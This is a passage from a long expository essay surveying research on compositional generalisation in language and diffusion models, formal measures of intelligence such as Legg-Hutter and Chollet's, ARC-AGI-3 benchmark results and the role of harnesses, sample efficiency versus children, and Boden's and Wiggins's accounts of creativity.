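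Reinforcement learning made more difference when the test required longer outputs than any in training. On this version of SCAN, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 18.6%. But when the researchers drew ten answers per command and counted a success if any was right, reinforcement learning and ordinary training tied at 23.8%. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to give correct combinations it could already produce occasionally. Ordinary training had also left the model more likely to fill its wrong answers with fragments common in the training set.

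Pre-training weakens this test, however, because C_train has to cover all of the model's training data, and outsiders can't check that none of it overlaps with C_test. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) avoids the problem by showing the model every example and asking for the rule.

Their inputs are strings of four letters, with two possible letters in each position, so there are 16 inputs. Each input goes with a grid of 16 cells, and each letter determines four of them. The model has to write a program that reproduces all 16 grids. The researchers convert the program to a table and count its entries. A program that lists the examples needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 entries. One that builds the grids from their parts needs an entry for each of the eight letters and for each of the four cells that letter determines, or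 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. Each example the program gets wrong adds 20 to the total. The score is 0 for a total of 320 or more and 100 for a total of 40.

OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter determined one row of the grid, 57.1 when it determined a square block, 27.3 for a column and 0.7 for four random cells. None of the 11 models, all from 2024 and 2025, averaged more than 10 on random cells. The rule has the same structure in every case and only the layout differs, so the models relied on the parts being next to each other in the text.

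People might also find rows easier than scattered cells, but Xu and colleagues didn't test people. They found that writing the rule is different from using it. When they gave the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 half the examples and asked for the remaining grids, it got all of them right in the row layout, but its programs for that layout averaged only 64.5.

### Composing in steps or answering directly

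A correct answer doesn't show whether a model combined known parts. Suppose f gives a film's director and g gives a person's year of birth. A model could compute g(f(x)) for *Cape Fear* by finding the director, Martin Scorsese, and then his birth year, 1942. It could also go straight from the film to the year.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on 18 tasks of this kind. It measured how often a model failed the combined question when it could answer both steps separately. The smallest Llama 3 model failed in 72% of these cases and the largest in 39%. Reasoning models did better, with OpenAI's o4-mini failing in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for the non-reasoning GPT-4o. Knowing the parts was therefore not enough for these models, which are now old.

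They then examined a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using the logit lens, a method that translates the network's internal state after each layer into the words it most resembles. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish answer. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without any detectable trace of the director. Whether the model used the intermediate step was only weakly related to its accuracy on a task (r² = 0.22).

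Which method the model used was more closely related to how it represents words as points in space. If a single shift in that space roughly takes every input of a task to its answer, the model tends to answer directly (r² = 0.65). The logit lens might miss an intermediate step that the network represents in some other form, but a second technique gave similar results. A person who has memorised a table of films and years would also answer without thinking of the director, so neither people nor models need to compose whenever they can.

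### Images as mosaics of training patches

Researchers can derive where the new combinations come from in one kind of image model. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture remains. Developers train it by adding noise to real pictures and adjusting the model to remove that noise. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) begin with the puzzle that a model that learned this task perfectly could never produce anything new.

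If y is the noisy picture and the x_i are the training pictures, the best possible direction in which to change y is

s(y) = Σ w_i (a·x_i − y) / (1 − a²)

Here, a falls from 1 to 0 as noise increases, and w_i is the probability that y is a noisy version of x_i. Each training picture pulls y towards a faded copy of itself. As y gets closer to one of these copies, the probability of that picture rises and its pull gets stronger, so y ends up as an exact copy of the picture. A model can therefore produce something original only if it fails to learn this formula.

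Convolutional networks, a common design for images, can't learn it because of two restrictions. The change to each pixel depends only on the patch of pixels around it (locality), and the network applies the same calculation everywhere in the picture (equivariance). Equivariance alone would only permit shifted copies of training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best formula that satisfies both restrictions. It resembles the one above, but each pixel has its own weights, calculated by comparing the patch around it with all the patches in the training pictures. Different parts of the picture can therefore come from different training pictures.

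They prove that if the process settles down, each pixel in the finished picture has the same value as the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. Their simplest example has only two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Each pixel in a finished picture must then be black or white, matching the majority of the patch around it. Any pattern of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meets this condition. In a picture 32 pixels wide, we can divide the columns into 16 pairs and colour each pair black or white, so two training pictures allow at least 2¹⁶ = 65,536 finished pictures.

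Kamb and Ganguli matched their formula's patch size to trained networks, then gave the formula and the networks the same starting noise. The formula predicted each picture the networks produced, with a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96 on small pictures of digits, clothes, objects and faces. It even predicted trousers with three legs. In the last steps the patches are only about five pixels wide, so the number of legs elsewhere in the picture can't affect what is drawn in any one part.

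The fit is worse for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. For these networks, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only copies. Locality is also only part of the explanation. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of a network on the same 1,000 faces. One with a wide view mostly copied them, the standard version produced new faces, and one with a narrow view produced distorted ones. But giving the standard version fewer internal channels blurred the faces, even though the width of its view hadn't changed. They conclude that a model produces good new pictures only when the biases of its design match the kind of picture it is meant to make.

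Text diffusion models are harder to explain. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to data made of separate symbols, but finds that locality and equivariance don't fully explain the output of models that fill in masked symbols. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that diffusion models trained on limited text or images produce output coherent over short distances but not overall, and that the coherent stretches grow with more training.

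### Choosing the parts

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) concludes from Kamb and Ganguli's theory that these pictures are only calculated combinations of image fragments, not true creations. But if the fragments are single pixels, every photograph and digital copy of a painting is such a combination too. Every English text recombines the letters of the alphabet. If the parts are whole sentences, hardly any new sentence recombines old ones.

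The choice of atoms also changes the measurements. In the tiny language of walking and jumping, atom divergence was 0.42 with words as atoms. With letters as atoms, it falls to 0.22, because most of the letters in "jump twice" are common in the training commands. With whole commands as atoms, it is 1. "Jump twice" is then an unknown primitive, so the test no longer meets the definition of compositional generalisation.

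Researchers mostly decide by judgement what counts as a part. Keysers and colleagues designed their rules to have "few and meaningful atoms". *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses the 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes that annotators had assigned to a set of videos. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) relaxes the condition on atoms, requiring only that each occur at least once in training. None of these choices is unreasonable, but a critic who can choose the parts after seeing an output can make the same output count as new or as old.

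*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows how a picture can be a new combination of objects but a familiar combination of their parts. Someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice may have seen a chicken eat it, and since both birds have beaks, the combination of beak and rice is already familiar. Kong and colleagues prove that a model can generate a new combination correctly if, for each lower-level part, all the inputs it depends on appeared together in some training example. Different parts can rely on different examples. They also prove that the hierarchy of parts can be recovered from pictures and captions, though only under assumptions that are hard to check for real pictures.

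One way to avoid circularity is to count something as a part only if it shortens the description. In Xu and colleagues' grid task, treating the four letters as separate parts gives a table of 40 entries, and treating whole strings as parts gives 320. Because the letters give the shorter table, we can choose them as the parts before judging any model's answers. The same test rules out letters as parts of a text's meaning, even though every text is a recombination of letters. Knowing what "j" does in other words doesn't help anyone predict what "jump" means, so splitting words into letters doesn't shorten a table of meanings.

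Like other measures based on description length, this one is hard to compute and depends on which body of work we try to compress. The parts that best describe a task may also differ from the parts a learner uses. A model that lists all 16 grids isn't recombining letters, even if its answers are perfect. To find out what a model does recombine, researchers have to propose some parts and predict its outputs from them, as Kamb and Ganguli did with patches. They fitted the patch size to the network, but once it was fixed, their predictions could have been wrong.

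### Whether people do more than recombine

If the parts are small enough, nobody does more than recombine them. Mathematicians can expand any new definition into older terms until only the basic vocabulary of set theory is left, and someone could likewise describe a child's first concept of a chair as a combination of shapes, colours and sensations. In this sense models only recombine, but that is no criticism of them, because people do the same.

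It also doesn't explain how a mind finds good combinations, which is most of the task. Someone with 1,000 concepts can choose five of them in about 8 × 10¹² ways, before deciding how to connect them, and hardly any of these combinations are worth considering. Tests of combinatorial creativity such as Kombine try to measure the ability to find good combinations, but SCAN doesn't, because each command already specifies which parts to combine.

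The claim that people do more than combine known parts makes sense only relative to the parts available at a given time. A person might add a part that no short combination of the existing ones could replace. Some concepts in physics, such as angular momentum, may be examples. Acquiring a new part isn't uniquely human, since Lake and Baroni's network learned what "dax" meant from examples in its input, but the experimenters had invented that part and demonstrated it.

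Benson-Tilsen's claim is about parts that nobody demonstrates, such as the child's concept of a chair. Most compositional tests can't detect whether a learner can find such parts, because they count as fair only if the learner has already met every primitive. The grid task comes closer, since the model has to discover for itself which cells belong together. Experimenters comparing people and models in an invented domain would have to leave its parts unnamed, then test whether each group finds them and uses them in new cases.

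## Measuring how much experience a new skill takes

Suppose two players master an unfamiliar game, one after ten attempts and the other after ten thousand. A test of final skill gives them equal scores, although most people would say the first player learned better. We could therefore measure the gap between people and models by comparing how much experience each needs to reach the same skill. The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence doesn't take experience into account, but a later one by the AI researcher François Chollet does. His definition led to a test on which models went from almost zero to human level within six months.

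### Reward added up over all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and that never gives a total reward above 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.

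The no-free-lunch theorem implies that any such comparison needs a weighting of tasks, and Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and gives 58 next. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, so such tests already reward a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

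The definition does rank some simple systems sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play only one fairly complicated game. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that only records which actions have led to reward, because that program makes some progress in many environments.

No program can compute K(μ) for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. V can't be calculated in practice either, because it is an average over unlimited interaction. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The choice of programming language also matters more for Υ than for K alone. If switching languages changes K(μ) by 100 bits, it changes that environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which could reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect the change to be small for reasonable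 languages.

Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would score on Υ. A person would exploit the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and they allow that some learning algorithms might not score far below people. Rewards earned from stored knowledge also count as much towards Υ as rewards earned by learning. A program that came with good strategies for a million simple environments would collect most of the rewards in them while learning hardly anything.

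### Dividing by priors and experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E)]

and the sum runs over every course of training C that brings the learner up to the required skill.

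| Term | Meaning | Can anyone compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| ω | How much we value success at the task | No, someone has to choose it |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving the task | No, someone has to choose it |
| Pr(C) | The probability that training takes course C | Roughly, by repeating the training |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty | No |
| P | Priors, the relevant knowledge the learner starts with | No |
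| E | Experience, the relevant new information it receives | No |

The last three terms all depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, R the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples, L₀ the learner at the start, L_t the learner at step t and d_t the data it receives at that step. Then

GD = K(S | R, L₀) / K(S)

P = [K(S) − K(S | L₀)] / K(S)

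E = Σ [K(S | L_t) − K(S | L_t, d_t)] / K(S)

GD is the share of the solution left unspecified by the learner and the shortest rule that fits the training examples. Chollet describes it as the share that these "explain", but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained. P is the share that the learner's initial state supplies. E is the sum of the relevant information in each lesson, excluding anything the learner has already absorbed.

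Chollet's example of generalisation difficulty uses labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fits them is "true if x is above 0". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the test point right, but is longer.

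Chollet therefore treats simplicity very differently from Legg and Hutter. In the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the shortest rule that fits the examples is also the right one, and it gives 10 as the next number. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards finding this rule, but under Chollet's measure the task has a generalisation difficulty of zero and adds nothing to the score.

As an invented example, suppose S is 1,000 bits long and the learner's initial state supplies 200 of them, so P is 0.2. R and the initial state together still leave 500 bits missing, so GD is 0.5. A learner that absorbs each fact the first time it meets it needs 800 relevant bits from its lessons, so E is 0.8 and the fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. Another learner starts with the same knowledge but has to meet the same facts repeatedly. It receives 1,800 relevant bits in all, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25.

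If a learner uses no randomness and ends up with S itself, P + E can't fall much below 1. Anyone could calculate S from that learner's initial state and its lessons, so together these must contain all 1,000 bits. The formula therefore penalises learners that waste information, and gives no credit for creating any. The same limit applied to the mathematician in the locked room. The limit can be looser for a learner that ends up with a longer program than S.

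Chollet intends this definition mainly as a guide to designing tests, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. To compare people with machines, Chollet recommends giving both the same set of tasks, fixing a skill level that both can reach, making their prior knowledge as similar as possible, and comparing how much experience each needs to reach that level.

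### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet published the first such test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on it. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

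High scores on grid puzzles don't necessarily mean that a model learns efficiently. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train it on the successful solutions, leaving it little to learn during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. As part of its evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbers for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor that numbering. In Chollet's terms, such training moves information into P, where nobody outside the company can measure it.

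ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, 25 of them public and 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most a handful of keys and a pointer. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by acting. Later levels combine mechanisms from earlier ones.

The designers can't compute any of Chollet's three terms, so they use substitutes. They measure experience by counting actions. They try to equalise priors by using only basic concepts such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and by leaving out words, numbers and cultural symbols. To make the games hard to prepare for, they avoid resemblances to existing video games and compare their own games with each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.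 This is a rough version of the description-length test for deciding what counts as a part.

### The human baseline and the squared ratio

To find out how many actions people need, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, each seeing it for the first time. The score for a level is

(human actions / model actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. Later levels count for more. A system can earn up to 115% on a level, so very efficient play on one level can offset slightly inefficient play on another. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the model in the first example would have to stop at 50 actions and would score nothing.

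A single score doesn't distinguish failing to finish from finishing inefficiently. A score of 25% could come from a system that learns every game and completes every level, but takes twice as many actions as a human, or from one that learns only a quarter of the games, playing those perfectly and making no progress in the others.

The foundation originally used the second-best player's action count on each level as the baseline, and later switched to the median for players who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level an early guess could rule out the shortest solution, so a very tight baseline partly measured luck. Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 60 actions, and a model takes 40. The model scores (24/40)² = 36% against the second-best player and (30/40)² = 56% against the median. The foundation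 raised the cap from 100% to 115% at the same time and reported that both changes together added about half a percentage point to scores. They could matter more for a model in the middle of the scale, as this example shows.

A model that reaches "human level" by completing every game does much better than the typical person tested. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. According to its figures, people completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. The private games are harder. The model's efficiency is measured against the people who completed each level, who were probably better than average on the hard ones.

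### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation released the test, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 were still below 1% when the foundation analysed 160 of their games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by July.

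In September the foundation published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The tests differed only in the harness, the software around the model. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal gives the results that the foundation announced on 4 December.

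| Results published in 2026 | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

GPT-6 Astra also learned with less experience than people. At its highest reasoning setting in the adapter, it scored 98.6%. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

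The leading models either fail to understand a game or understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even a model that solved a game would probably need much more exploration than a person. This is still true of systems that try actions more or less blindly.

This is strong evidence against the claim that models always need more experience than people to learn something new. The organisers fixed the tasks, the human comparison and the measure of success before they saw the result, so they couldn't easily dismiss it by redefining the skill. The models also learned these games in the prompt, with frozen weights, which is how Demski expected them to cope with unfamiliar problems. Benson-Tilsen doubted that models could quickly form concepts to fit a new context, but a model that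 discovers how an unfamiliar game works seems to do this at least on a small scale.

Smaller systems have made similar progress. Frieder's competition entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), ran an open model with 176 billion parameters on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about each game's rules in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. The model's weights were not trained on the test games. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

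### How much the harness contributes

GPT-6 Astra scored either 37 points below the human baseline or almost level with it, depending on the harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. Constantin also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the adapter. In the standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement for two months.

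OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. On the official leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of one game, but Sol completed all six with these settings. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had also completed it.

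The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, because a person playing these games remembers why they made the last move. The standard harness is more like making someone forget their reasoning after every move and rely on a notebook. However, it has the advantage of treating all companies' models alike, and ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions. The foundation had planned to use no special harness for official scores, but now reports both results.

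The harness in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds more than memory. It has the model write its theory of each game as a computer program. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails. On the 25 public games, three models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with the basic harness and between 86.1% and 99.2% with this one. With Claude Fable 5, it needed 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

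Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the harness and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. With the full harness, the model scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model had to describe its theory in prose instead of code, and to 52.4% when the harness no longer stopped a plan after a failed prediction. On one level, the model took 1,219 actions with prose notes and 279 with a program. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models could already understand unfamiliar environments but needed the right harness to use their knowledge.

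That conclusion is plausible, but some of the knowledge may come from the harness's designers. The foundation excludes public games from its official scores because designers can study them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier trial in which researchers built a harness around three public games. That harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game and left it at 0% on another. However, Schema has also worked on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, where GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games in the basic harness at maximum effort and all 21 with Schema.

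Counting only actions also ignores the computation between them, when a model may write programs and consider thousands of possible moves. Astra's 98.6% run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, whereas the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize suggests that the energy a person's brain uses is a closer equivalent to the cost of running a model, and that energy costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. The result is about experience in the game, and a different choice of budget could reverse it. At equal cost, for example, people might still be far ahead.

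### Why the organisers don't call it general intelligence

ARC Prize defines an AGI as a system that could learn every skill people can, using no more resources than they do. The foundation calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but gives several reasons for not calling Astra an AGI. The games have a narrow format, with deterministic rules, a definite goal and an end. Much of what people learn in the real world has none of these features. The foundation had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI.

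These are good reasons, because no finite set of games can establish that a system could learn every skill. But the foundation intends to design new tests whenever models master the old ones. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks meant to require new ideas. Demski's god-of-the-gaps complaint applies to the series as a whole, though less to each test, because the foundation states in advance what would count as success. If it had listed all its tests in 2019, we would know how much of the original gap remains.

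The models' success also challenges the organisers' broader theory. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that a model can reason well only in domains where it has enough knowledge and where a program can check its answers, while human reasoning has no such limit. The organisers designed these games to require almost no domain knowledge, yet the models learned to play them. The theory could still hold if the models had practised on similar games. The foundation had already warned that developers could train on large numbers of artificial lookalikes, and nobody outside a company can check whether it did.

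### Experience before the game starts

People and models both bring a great deal of experience to a new game, and action counts don't measure any of it. A person has spent decades handling objects and may have played hundreds of games, while a model has read about most of the games ever published. The ARC games differ from existing ones, but they include elements that both people and models have met before, such as mazes with patrolling guards and single-use refuelling stations.

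The difference is much larger if we count all experience from the beginning. A child hears roughly two to seven million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. Even with the 3,000-fold reduction that Benson-Tilsen thought unlikely within a few years, a model would still read about 37 times as many words as the 13-year-old had heard.

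Children also see, touch and move, and might learn from that what models have to learn from text. Sight alone can't explain why children need fewer words than models, because children who are blind from birth learn to speak from about as many words as sighted children. But blind children still handle objects and take part in conversations, which models don't do in pre-training.

To narrow the gap between the number of words that people and language models learn from, the BabyLM Challenge limits entrants to 100 million words of training data, or 10 million in a stricter version. In the first round in 2023, the winning model roughly matched Llama 2 on a test of grammar, although Llama 2 had trained on about two trillion tokens. The enormous training sets of commercial models therefore seem largely unnecessary for learning grammar.

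Results for other abilities were less encouraging in the later rounds. The 2024 winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. Entries that used more computing power generally did better, so some of the progress came from using more computation on the same text. None of the entries that also learned from pictures beat the organisers' baseline models, and even good entries did only slightly better than chance on questions about everyday facts. For 2025, the organisers limited models to ten passes through the text, because earlier models had often made many more. They also added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a teacher model.

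A 13-year-old who has heard 100 million words can follow a long argument, learn algebra and explain the rules of a game, and no BabyLM model comes close. The same kind of network can therefore look more efficient than a person or vastly less efficient, depending on whether we count experience from the first move of a game or from the first word of training. Benson-Tilsen's claim about sample efficiency mainly concerned learning from the beginning, so the ARC-AGI-3 results do little to refute it.

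Some evidence suggests that solving puzzles like ARC's doesn't require pre-training on text. CompressARC, listed by ARC Prize, trains a new network on each puzzle alone by looking for a short description of it. It solves roughly 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. Faisal reports that by December, a 76-million-parameter network with no pre-training had scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. These networks were trained on far less data than any adult has seen, but their designers used what they knew about ARC puzzles to choose the design and training method, so some of the relevant knowledge came from people.

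### Whether evolution counts as training

If evolution counts as training, people have had hundreds of millions of years of it, but very little information from that time could reach a newborn. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it can hold at most about 0.8 gigabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. Children have to learn facts such as dates and place names, and they learn whichever language they grow up with, so the genome doesn't supply any particular one. But it could supply an excellent way of learning and some basic concepts, such as that of an object.

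Chollet's formula shows why this choice matters so much. If we treat evolution as part of the learner's initial state, it goes into P, which counts only the useful information that evolution left behind. If we treat it as training, it goes into E, which also counts relevant information that the learner received but failed to absorb. Evolution therefore looks far more wasteful when it is counted in E than in P. The same is true of pre-training. If a model needed a thousand examples to learn a concept and a child needed three, the concept adds no more to the model's P than to the child's.

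A comparison should at least treat both sides alike. ARC-AGI-3 compares adults with fully trained models, so everything that happened earlier goes into P for both. One could instead count everything, including evolution and pre-training, as experience. Comparing a child's 100 million words with a model's 11 trillion treats the two differently, because it counts the model's learning from random weights but not the evolution that shaped the child. That comparison is still informative about learning a language or a body of facts, since children are born with neither. It is much less informative about where basic concepts come from, because nobody knows how much of a concept such as "object" or "chair" a child has to learn.

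## Defining creativity and testing for it

Tests of how fast a learner picks up skills, such as ARC-AGI-3, leave out much of what people mean by creativity. Someone could learn every existing board game in a few moves and never invent one. The standard definition in psychology, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012, is that an idea is creative if it is both original and effective. This excludes a string of random words, which is original but useless, and an answer copied from a textbook, which works but isn't original.

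The definition doesn't specify who the idea must be new to. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (for "historical") if nobody has had it before. If a pupil works out Pythagoras's theorem without having heard of it, the idea is P-creative but not H-creative. P-creativity is close to what Benson-Tilsen calls originariness, except that a P-creative idea must also be valuable.

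Checking for H-creativity would require searching everything anyone has ever thought, which is practical only in special cases such as open mathematical problems. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) therefore study only P-creativity in *Creative Priming*. They add that the distinction is collapsing for language models, because little that people already know will be new to a model that has absorbed most human knowledge. That would be right if "new to the model" meant missing from its training data, but they judge novelty against a record of a model's other answers, so a model that recited an obscure poem for the first time would count as original.

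Boden also distinguished three ways of being creative. In combinatorial creativity, someone puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Unlike in compositional generalisation, the creator has to choose the combination. In exploratory creativity, someone finds new possibilities within an existing conceptual space, as when an organist harmonises a hymn tune in the style of Bach. In transformational creativity, someone changes the rules that define the space. Boden's example is Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, at a time when chemists thought only of chains.

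### Searching for ideas and searching for rules

Boden didn't say exactly how changing a conceptual space differs from searching it well. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) makes the distinction precise with four components. The table applies them to benzene.

| Component | Meaning | In the benzene example |
|---|---|---|
| U | The universe of all possible concepts | Every arrangement of atoms |
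| R | Rules for which concepts belong to the space | Carbon atoms form open chains |
| T | The creator's method of searching | Add another atom to the end |
| E | Rules for which concepts are valuable | The structure explains the chemical data |

The conceptual space C consists of the members of U that R accepts. The creator starts from an empty concept and applies T repeatedly. Anything this search produces that E accepts is a valuable creation.

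Wiggins separates T from R because two people can work in the same style with different skill. An expert organist and a beginner may both know the rules of Bach's harmony, but only the expert can apply them at first sight. The separation also helps diagnose failures. If C contains nothing valuable under E, the creator needs new rules. If it contains valuable concepts that T never reaches, the creator needs a better method. T may also produce concepts outside C, and if they are valuable under E, Wiggins suggests extending R to include them.

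Wiggins then describes transformation as the same kind of search one level up. The rules are strings in some language, so the creator can search through possible versions of R and T. A new version is valuable if it leads to at least one new concept that E accepts. This search needs no machinery beyond what exploration uses, so in the formal account transformational creativity differs from exploratory creativity only in level.

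Even the level assigned to a single discovery depends on how we write the rules. If R requires carbon atoms to form open chains, Kekulé changed R. If R requires only that each carbon atom have four bonds, the ring was already in C, and he changed T by letting the ends of a chain join. If T already allowed any two atoms to join, he was only exploring. Wiggins calls Boden's boundary "ill-defined" and notes that an outside observer often couldn't tell such events apart.

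The level also doesn't indicate how important an idea is. A change of rules might add only one dull concept, and a long search under the old rules might find something nobody else could reach. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, quote Boden's remark that Nobel Prizes go to ingenious problem solving, not to revolutions.

A practical difference remains, because a creator can judge a new set of rules only by searching the space it defines. If one search takes 1,000 steps, comparing 1,000 sets of rules takes a million steps. Wiggins also thinks that creators must be aware of their rules to transform them, and puts happy accidents in a separate category. But the framework uses this awareness only for writing down and revising the rules, which a program could do.

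Nobody has written down R for a language model, so anyone who classifies its output as exploratory or transformational has to supply the rules. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) sort methods for generating research ideas by Boden's three kinds of creativity and describe transformational creativity as "still elusive". They classify each method mainly by how it works and the kind of idea it should therefore produce. Their conclusion is an informed judgement about the methods, and no one has tested it by measuring the ideas.

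### Originality as a distance

Albalak and colleagues replace both halves of the standard definition with numbers. They convert each answer into an embedding and take the distance between two answers to be 1 − cos θ, with a maximum of 1, where θ is the angle between the embeddings. An answer's deviation is its mean distance from a reference set of answers to the same prompt. Its creativity is

c = deviation × σ((q − q₀)/τ)

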